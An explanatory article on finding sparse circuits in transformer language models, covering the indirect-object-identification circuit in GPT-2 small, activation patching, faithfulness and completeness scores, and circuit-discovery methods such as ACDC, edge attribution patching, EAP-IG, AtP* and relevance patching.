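# Learning sparse circuits in language models

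## Circuits, components and how a circuit is judged

A circuit in a language model is a small set of the model's internal parts, with the connections between them, that reproduces one of the model's behaviours. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as using a plural verb after a plural subject. Circuits are a central topic in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations a trained neural network performs. Researchers first traced circuits in vision models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) then laid the groundwork for tracing them in transformers, the architecture of nearly all present-day language models. The early circuits took months to find by hand, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly used algorithms to search for them.

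### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called the logit, for how well it would fit next. A higher logit means a higher probability. A transformer computes these scores in layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then applies an attention block, made up of several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head at the last word may copy information from an earlier name. The MLP block processes each position separately.

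All of these parts communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors kept separately for each position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention block, m is the output of the MLP block, and r(0) is the vector the token started with. A component reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding its own output. Nothing gets overwritten. So a head in layer 2 doesn't need layers 3 to 8 to pass its message along: the message stays in the sum, and a head in layer 9 can pick it up directly, unless some component in between has written the negative of it.

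This makes it natural to draw the model as a directed graph. The nodes are components, which at the coarsest level are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. Information only flows forward through the layers, so the graph has no loops. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks spread evenly over 12 layers. Each has an edge to every component in later layers.

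A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph, containing only a few of its nodes and edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success. Researchers also define nodes differently. Arora and colleagues count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, while Bayat Makou and colleagues ignore positions.

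### Neurons, and why anyone wants a small circuit

Researchers can also draw a finer graph whose nodes are individual neurons. An MLP block expands the vector it reads into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one of the numbers in the longer list after the nonlinear function has been applied. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

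Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. Concepts whose directions overlap interfere somewhat when they are active together, but the interference stays low as long as most concepts are absent from most texts. A single neuron then overlaps with several of these directions and responds to all the concepts they represent.

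The first evidence for this explanation came from very small networks trained on synthetic data. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed polysemantic neurons forming in these networks. It did not measure superposition in real models, and presented it there as a suspicion consistent with observation. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemanticity arose incidentally from sparse regularization or from noise in the neurons, even with no shortage of dimensions.

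A circuit is hard to interpret, even when it is correct, if its parts are polysemantic, meaning that each does several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for attention heads as well as neurons. The problem motivates the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, each ideally representing a single concept.

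A sparse circuit is also easier to understand. The whole model reproduces its own behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it, whereas a person can examine each component in a circuit of a couple of dozen and try to work out what it does. However, a smaller circuit usually reproduces less of the behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) suggest judging circuits along the whole curve of size against performance. They find 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

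### What a finished explanation looks like

The best-known worked example is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 such sentences, generated from 15 templates, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

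Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back at the first and signal where it was |
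| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the name as well, but lower its logit |
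| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying, with varying fidelity, if the regular name movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the name to avoid, rather than the name itself. They separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Scrambling the name information while keeping the position intact reduced the model's margin in favour of "Mary" from 3.55 to 2.45 logits. Keeping the name intact but reversing the position reduced the margin to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit.

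An explanation like this should predict the model's mistakes. If the circuit works by detecting the duplicated name, then mentioning Mary a second time in an extra sentence should cause errors. Doing so raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLP blocks almost entirely unexplained, and could only speculate that the negative name movers help the model to hedge.

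### Patching and ablation

We can guess what head 8.6 does by looking at its attention pattern. We test the guess with an intervention called activation patching. We run the model, swap one internal activation for another, and see whether the output changes.

The procedure needs a pair of prompts. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". The prompt of interest is the clean prompt, and the minimally changed one with a different correct answer is the counterfactual prompt (many papers say "corrupted"). Patching then takes three forward passes:

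1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store those as well.
3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its stored value from the other run, and let everything downstream recompute.

In noising, the third run uses the clean prompt, but one head's activation comes from the counterfactual run. If the preference for "are" collapses, that head was necessary for it. In denoising, the third run uses the counterfactual prompt, but one component's activation comes from the clean run. If the preference for "are" returns, that component was sufficient to restore it. The toy cases below show why Heimersheim and Nanda insist that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

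The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components the test can detect. Suppose the model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that respond to the language. The test misses components that handle only what the two prompts share, so the Louvre comparison would not detect a component that only makes the answer a place name.

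Ordinary patching changes a component's output everywhere the model later uses it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their study, changes it at only one chosen destination and so tests a single edge. They used it to work backwards from the logits. They first found the heads that directly affect the output, which are the name movers and negative name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the S-inhibition heads. A further round led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

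To test a whole circuit, one has to switch off everything outside it, and "off" turns out to be ambiguous. There are several ways to ablate a component:

- Zero ablation sets its activation to 0. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on the usual average value as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over a dataset. This erases whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.
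- Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation on another prompt. When that prompt is the counterfactual one, this is the same operation as noising.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument from Chan and colleagues for using activations resampled from another prompt. They argue that zeros and averages both push the model into internal states that no actual text would produce, so we may learn little from its behaviour there. A resampled activation is at least one that the component does produce. But resampling also adds the other prompt's content instead of only removing something, and a fully resampled model tends to give the other prompt's answer.

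### Faithfulness and completeness

The usual yardstick for the output is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(correct token) − logit(counterfactual token)

For "The parents", the logit difference is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Subtracting cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as a component that only predicts that a verb comes next. The measure also suits the architecture, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so contribute roughly additively to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, but they warn that a patch that breaks the model can lower the wrong answer's score more than the right one's and so look like an improvement.

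Two scores build on it. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model M, m(∅) for the value when every node is ablated, m(C) for the circuit running alone with its complement ablated, and m(M∖C) for the model with the circuit ablated and everything else left running. Following Arora and colleagues:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

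Faithfulness should be 1, since the circuit should be able to perform the task by itself. Completeness, despite its name, should be 0, since the rest of the model should not be able to perform the task without the circuit.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything brings it to 0. The circuit alone gives 3.6, so its faithfulness is 3.6/4.0 = 0.9. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model gives 0.4, so the circuit's completeness is 0.4/4.0 = 0.1. This would be a good circuit by current standards.

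The score depends on the baseline m(∅), which tends to get too little attention. Resampling from counterfactual prompts instead might well have driven the fully ablated model's logit difference to −4.0. A circuit with the same logit difference of 3.6 would then have scored (3.6 + 4.0)/(4.0 + 4.0) = 0.95. In practice, the circuit's logit difference would change too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in the method often shift the score considerably.

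Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes a circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small research model, with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was more than three times that of the whole model. Such scores are possible because some components, like the negative name movers, push against the right answer. A circuit that omits them can appear to recover all of the model's behavior with only half of the helpful components. One remedy is to compare entire output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalizes deviations in both directions but is also sensitive to a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

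Still, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, regard faithfulness as what justifies studying a circuit in place of the full model. The IOI circuit is fairly faithful. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. But a high faithfulness score does not make a circuit unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted many structurally different circuits that perform the same task interchangeably.

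### Components that act jointly

Both scores measure a circuit as a whole, but many methods for finding circuits test components one at a time. When components act jointly, the results of these individual tests can disagree with the scores, as two toy cases show.

In the first, components A and B both feed the output, and either is sufficient. The logit difference is 4.0 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Ablating either one alone leaves it at 4.0, so a test that ablates one component at a time, restoring each before the next, would exclude both, even though together they account for the entire logit difference. If the test instead leaves A ablated after seeing no change, ablating B drops the logit difference to 0, so B stays in the circuit. If the test had started with B, it would have kept A.

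In the second case, the output requires both A and B. Ablating either one brings the logit difference to 0, so ablation finds both. Denoising starts from the counterfactual run and restores one component at a time. Restoring A alone does nothing because B still has its counterfactual value, and vice versa, so in this case denoising misses both.

The scores behave oddly too if someone proposes a circuit that contains only half of the pair:

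| Toy case | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | A only | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | A only | 0 | 0 |

When either of the two components suffices, a half-circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful, and the omission can be detected only from its completeness score. When both components are needed, the half-circuit gets a perfect completeness score but a lower faithfulness score, so both numbers should be reported.

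Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these structures OR gates and AND gates, and add the ADDER gate for components whose contributions simply sum, so that removing any one of them has an effect. They sorted the edges of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small into these types and then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a single OR edge barely changed the output. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from how they classed the edges, since they labeled an edge OR when a denoising search found it and a noising search did not. A more informative result is that OR gates almost exclusively joined heads with the same function in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, while AND gates typically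 joined heads with different functions.

Real models contain both patterns, at least approximately. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Similarly, the model could still perform the task after losing any one MLP block except the first, but losing all the later ones together destroyed its performance. Backups don't always compensate so fully. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, and the remaining 30% is often large enough to notice.

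Testing every subset of components would reveal all of this, but a circuit of 26 heads already has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only some of them, using a stricter definition of completeness than the ratio above. It requires that, for any subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K perform about as well as the full model without K. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small discrepancies. But when they built K one node at a time, each time choosing a node that increased the discrepancy, it reached 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The sets that produced large discrepancies mostly combined heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what, if anything, those heads had in common.

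## Scoring connections by patching and by gradients

Wang and colleagues decided by hand which edges to patch next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates this step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests the edges of the graph in a fixed order. ACDC is slow because each test needs its own run of the model. Most later methods instead estimate the effect of each patch from gradients. This takes only a few runs in total, but the estimates can be badly wrong for some components.

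### ACDC tests one edge at a time

ACDC needs a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts with a counterfactual prompt for each, and a threshold τ. It first runs the model on the counterfactual prompts and stores the activations. Then it starts from the complete graph G and cuts it down to a smaller graph H:

1. Sort the components from the output back to the input, so that the final logits come first.
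2. Take the next component v and go through its parents, the earlier components whose outputs it reads. For each parent w, replace w's contribution to v's input with the stored counterfactual value. The edges from w to other components stay as they were, and edges removed earlier keep their counterfactual values.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of the patched model, averaged over the prompts.
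4. Remove the edge permanently if KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise keep it.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.02. If patching an edge raises the divergence to 0.03, ACDC removes the edge, and 0.03 becomes the new starting point. If patching the next edge raises it to 0.30, ACDC keeps that edge. The threshold limits the increase at each step but not the total, so many small increases can add up.

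Working backwards from the output saves effort because once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, it can't affect the output, so its incoming edges can be removed too. The parents can be taken in any order, but on one task the order changed the resulting circuit.

The best-known result is on the greater-than task, where a model given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" should continue with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. All 68 belonged to a circuit researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. The version of the manual circuit used for comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them.

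That run used the task's own metric, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, instead of the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585. To measure performance across all thresholds, one can plot the share of the manual circuit's edges that ACDC finds against the share of other edges that it wrongly keeps, and take the area under the curve. Perfect recovery scores 1 and guessing about 0.5. On greater-than, ACDC scored 0.853 with the KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. The 68-edge circuit therefore shows what ACDC can do at a well-chosen threshold, but a user studying a new task has no manual circuit to guide that choice.

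ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. On indirect object identification (IOI), a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit, but none of the negative name movers. ACDC found those only at a much lower threshold, about 0.004, where it kept 443 edges and included several heads that the manual study had not listed. When the metric was logit difference, ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold.

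Patching is slow because every edge needs its own forward pass over the prompts. Each component connects to every later one, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the edges. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. With one input per head, the count would be 11,611. ACDC's IOI run used this smaller graph and took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, while runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. A larger model has many more edges to test, and each pass takes more compute.

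### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these separate runs with a linear approximation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned it into edge attribution patching (EAP), a method for finding circuits.

Let e be the vector that passes along an edge, and let L be the metric, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge changes e from its clean value to its counterfactual value. If L were a straight line in e, its slope at the clean value would tell us the effect of any change. L is not a straight line, but a first-order Taylor expansion treats it as one:

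L(e_counterfactual) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_counterfactual − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The last term is the edge's attribution score. It is the dot product of the gradient on the clean prompt and the difference between the two activations.

One backward pass supplies the gradients for all the edges. A component's input is the sum of what its parents send it, so a small change in any parent's contribution has the same effect as that change in the input as a whole. All edges into the same input therefore share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources (the heads, the MLP blocks and the token embedding) and 445 inputs. EAP needs one difference vector for each source and one gradient for each input, and it gets them from three passes:

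1. A forward pass on the counterfactual prompt, to store the activations.
2. A forward pass on the clean prompt, to store its activations and compute the metric.
3. A backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt.

All 32,491 scores are then dot products between stored vectors. The method needs only three passes, however many edges the model has. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and its compute grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues describe. The gradient method still needs far less compute.

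EAP can't use the KL divergence as its metric because every edge would get a score of zero. On the clean run, the divergence compares the model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum of 0 and its gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as the logit difference.

They compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks: IOI, greater-than, and a docstring task in which a four-layer model without MLP blocks completes the documentation of a Python function. EAP had the largest area under the curve for agreement with the manual circuits on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the largest on the third. Three tasks in small models are not much evidence, and the manual circuits contain errors. Still, the result is surprisingly good for a method that needs only three passes.

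This is even more surprising because EAP's estimates were poor. On the docstring task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. So EAP can pick out many of the right edges without measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on what remains, which did better on the docstring task than EAP alone.

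### Where a single gradient fails

The approximation can be off by far more than a factor of two. Suppose a unit outputs sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Let z be 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the counterfactual prompt.

The output is 0.9975 on the clean prompt and 0.0025 on the counterfactual one, so patching changes it by about −0.995. The slope of a sigmoid is sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)), which at z = 6 is about 0.0025. The gradient estimate is therefore (−6 − 6) × 0.0025, or about −0.03.

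The unit switches almost completely from on to off, yet its score is about 34 times too small. A unit in such a flat region is called saturated. The gradient is accurate for a tiny change in z, which would have almost no effect. But patching makes a large change, which crosses a steep part of the curve that the slope at the starting point doesn't reflect.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

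Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on which inputs a network relies on, takes the average slope over the whole way from one value to the other. For a single unit this gives the exact answer, because the average slope over an interval times its length equals the total change. In practice one samples the slope at m points and averages. Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. With their spacing of the points, the sigmoid example gives:

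| Steps (m) | Values of z | Estimated change (true value −0.995) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as EAP) | 6 | −0.030 |
| 2 | 0, 6 | −1.515 |
| 3 | −2, 2, 6 | −0.850 |
| 5 | −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6, 6 | −0.984 |
| 10 | −4.8 to 6 in steps of 1.2 | −0.994 |

Five steps reduce the error to about 1%. With two steps, the midpoint falls on the steepest part of the curve and gets too much weight.

In a real model, EAP-IG doesn't move each unit's activation along a straight line. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, feeds the blend in at the bottom, and lets all the activations follow. The score of the edge from u to v is

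(z′_u − z_u) · average over k = 1, …, m of ∂L/∂(input of v), taken at the blend with share k/m of the clean prompt

where z_u is u's output on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the counterfactual one. Because every unit moves at once, and not necessarily in a straight line, the guarantee of an exact answer for a single unit no longer holds. Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations themselves, which stays closer to the single-unit case. But they have to do this layer by layer, so the cost grows with the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions produced about equally faithful circuits.

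Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so EAP-IG with m = 5 takes about five times as much compute as EAP. This is still far less than thousands of patching runs would take. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, because the blended prompts give outputs that differ from the clean ones and the gradient there isn't zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Besides IOI and greater-than, they used gendered pronouns after the names of professions, countries given their capitals, subject–verb agreement, and hypernymy, which means naming the category that a thing belongs to. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six:

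- On greater-than, EAP-IG was ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits, and on capitals by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, without which the circuit can't do the task.
- On hypernymy, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, while EAP was only halfway there.
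- On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. A circuit built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8.
- On the pronoun task, both fell short of true patching in circuits of up to 500 edges but still scored above 0.8.

The hypernymy result should be treated with some caution. Circuits built from true patching scores did not reach full faithfulness on this task, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have scored so high by leaving out heads that push the model away from the right answer.

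It isn't obvious why EAP-IG works better than EAP. Its scores correlated more strongly with true patching effects on every task, always above 0.8. But its errors were hardly smaller on average, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the true ranking. Its ranking was better among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

Another comparison suggests that the sigmoid example isn't typical of the errors that occur in practice. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the counterfactual prompt. This doesn't help in the sigmoid example, because the curve is flat at both ends and the estimate stays at −0.03. Yet EAP-IG beat the two-gradient average on only one task, subject–verb agreement. In these tasks, EAP's largest errors may mostly involve units that are flat on the clean prompt but not on the counterfactual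 one.

### AtP\*: looking for what the gradient missed

If a component's score is too high, a circuit search can correct the error by actually patching the top-ranked components and discarding those that don't matter. A score that is wrongly near zero is harder to fix, because finding the missed component would mean patching everything. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies the causes of such misses. It focuses on individual components rather than edges, but even then patching everything can be infeasible. On a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons if each position is counted separately.

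One cause is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights with a softmax, which turns raw scores into shares that add up to 1. If only one token's key changes, the weight on that token follows a sigmoid curve, so a head that attends almost entirely to one token is in the situation of the sigmoid example. AtP\* therefore doesn't use a gradient for this step. It recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and applies the gradient only to the rest of the model:

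score = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · ∂L/∂(attention weights)

Doing this for all the queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

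AtP\* reduces such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. Kramár and colleagues call this GradDrop. If the indirect effect runs through the blocked layer, only the direct effect remains. AtP\* then averages the absolute values of the scores. The extra backward passes make it use more compute than plain attribution patching, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the compute they need.

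The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and measured how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than methods that patched components in groups, and the two corrections further reduced the number of important components it missed. For attention components, most of the gain came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when scores were averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another. For neurons scored over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving out both corrections.

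They also give a way to check for remaining misses. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the others, and compare the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on how large a missed effect could be, assuming that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps EAP's three passes but changes what the backward pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces a network's output back through its layers and divides the credit among the inputs. The score has the same form as before:

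RelP score = (counterfactual activation − clean activation) · ρ

Here ρ replaces the gradient. To compute it, one treats certain parts of the model as constants during the backward pass, which makes the model linear or nearly linear. The forward pass stays the same.

The first such part is normalization. Before a transformer block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. RelP freezes the scaling factor at its clean value. For example, suppose that the model divides a vector by its length and then reads off the first coordinate, and that patching turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The true change in the result is −1. But the gradient estimate is 0, because at (1, 0) stretching the vector makes no difference after rescaling, and a tiny sideways push hardly alters the first coordinate. With the length frozen at 1, the estimate is −1, which is correct. Nanda had already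 observed that attribution patching does badly on the residual stream, where a patch replaces a large vector, and had recommended this fix.

Second, RelP freezes the gates in activation functions. SiLU, for example, computes x · sigmoid(x). RelP treats the sigmoid as a fixed multiplier, so the function becomes a straight line through zero.

Attention patterns can be frozen in the same way. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, so with fixed weights it is linear in those vectors. But freezing the weights removes all credit for changing where a head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in the IOI circuit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP independently at about the same time, do use it.

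The last change is the half rule, which halves the gradient through a product. Many newer models have MLP blocks that multiply two branches, both computed from the same input. In the simplest case the output is x · x. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, the output drops by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the gradient estimate is −3 × 6 = −18, because it counts the entire product once for each branch. Halving the gradient gives −9, the correct value.

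RelP still relies on the clean prompt alone, so it doesn't solve saturation in general. Suppose the input to a SiLU unit is −6 on the clean prompt and 6 on the counterfactual one. The unit's output then rises by 6. The gate is nearly closed on the clean prompt, at 0.0025, and RelP keeps it at that value, so it estimates a rise of only 12 × 0.0025, or about 0.03.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of the models to two decimal places, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

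| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. Its largest gains were on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where attribution patching was close to useless. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP did better than attribution patching but still not well. The correlations were measured on only one task and for large components, not single edges.

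RelP also takes less compute than integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used 10 backward passes for integrated gradients and one for RelP, but still found more faithful circuits of neurons with RelP.

### Turning scores into a circuit

ACDC produces a circuit directly, while the gradient methods produce a score for each edge. The simplest way to turn these scores into a circuit is to keep the k edges with the highest scores, as Syed and colleagues do, or every edge that scores above a threshold. Smaller circuits are usually less faithful, so researchers typically report results for a range of sizes.

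Most methods rank by the absolute value of the score. Ranking by signed score would favour components that help with the task and drop those that work against it, such as the negative name movers, so the resulting circuit would outperform the model it is supposed to explain. Signed scores can also average to zero across prompts when an edge helps on half of them and hurts on the other half, so Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging.

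The top k edges don't necessarily connect. An edge from head A to head B may score highly while no edge out of B is selected, in which case A's effect on B never reaches the output. A component with no incoming edges is also useless in a test that patches everything outside the circuit, because all of its inputs come from the counterfactual prompt, as if it had been left out. Hanna and colleagues therefore remove components that have no parents or no children, and repeat until every remaining component has both. This can remove the entire circuit, as it did for EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges on subject–verb agreement.

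Hanna and colleagues grow the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Every component then has a path to the output, though some may still lack inputs. These circuits were more faithful than those made from the top k edges.

### Single effects and joint effects

Even perfectly accurate scores could mislead when components act jointly, because each score measures the effect of patching one edge or component while the rest of the model runs normally.

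In the earlier toy case where either A or B suffices, both would score 0 and rank at the bottom. In the case where the output needs both, each would score the full 4, so their scores would add up to 8, although the total that can be lost is only 4.

ACDC handles redundant edges somewhat better. Because it leaves removed edges patched, it keeps the second edge it tests in a redundant pair, though it never goes back to restore the first. Hanna and colleagues also note that scoring edges independently, even with true patching, may be less accurate than ACDC.

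EAP-IG measures more than single effects, because blending the prompts changes A and B together. Suppose both go steadily from 1 to 0 and the output is 4 × (1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)), a smooth version of the case where either suffices. On the clean prompt, the gradient for each is 0. When A and B are both at 0.5, it is 2, because neither alone still provides the full output. With many steps, A and B each score 2 in absolute value, which adds up to the correct total of 4. This may partly explain why EAP-IG sometimes found more faithful circuits than true patching scores did. But A and B also score 2 each when both are needed and the output is 4 × A × B. Equal scores can therefore mean that a circuit needs both components or only one, and one has to test them together to find out which.

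## Learning which components to keep together

ACDC and the gradient methods evaluate edges one at a time. Another approach optimises the whole circuit at once. It gives every component or edge a gate, a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept), and adjusts all the gates together by gradient descent. The full set of gates is called a mask. Because the loss is computed on the whole masked model, the gradient for each gate depends on the current values of the other gates.

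### The objective

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the problem as choosing the circuit C that minimises

average over prompt pairs of D(full model's output ‖ circuit's output), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

Here |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and in the full graph, c is the required sparsity, and D is usually the KL divergence. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 possible circuits, far too many to try. Letting the gates take values between 0 and 1 makes gradient descent possible.

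A simpler version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

loss = D(full model's output ‖ masked model's output) + λ · (number of open gates)

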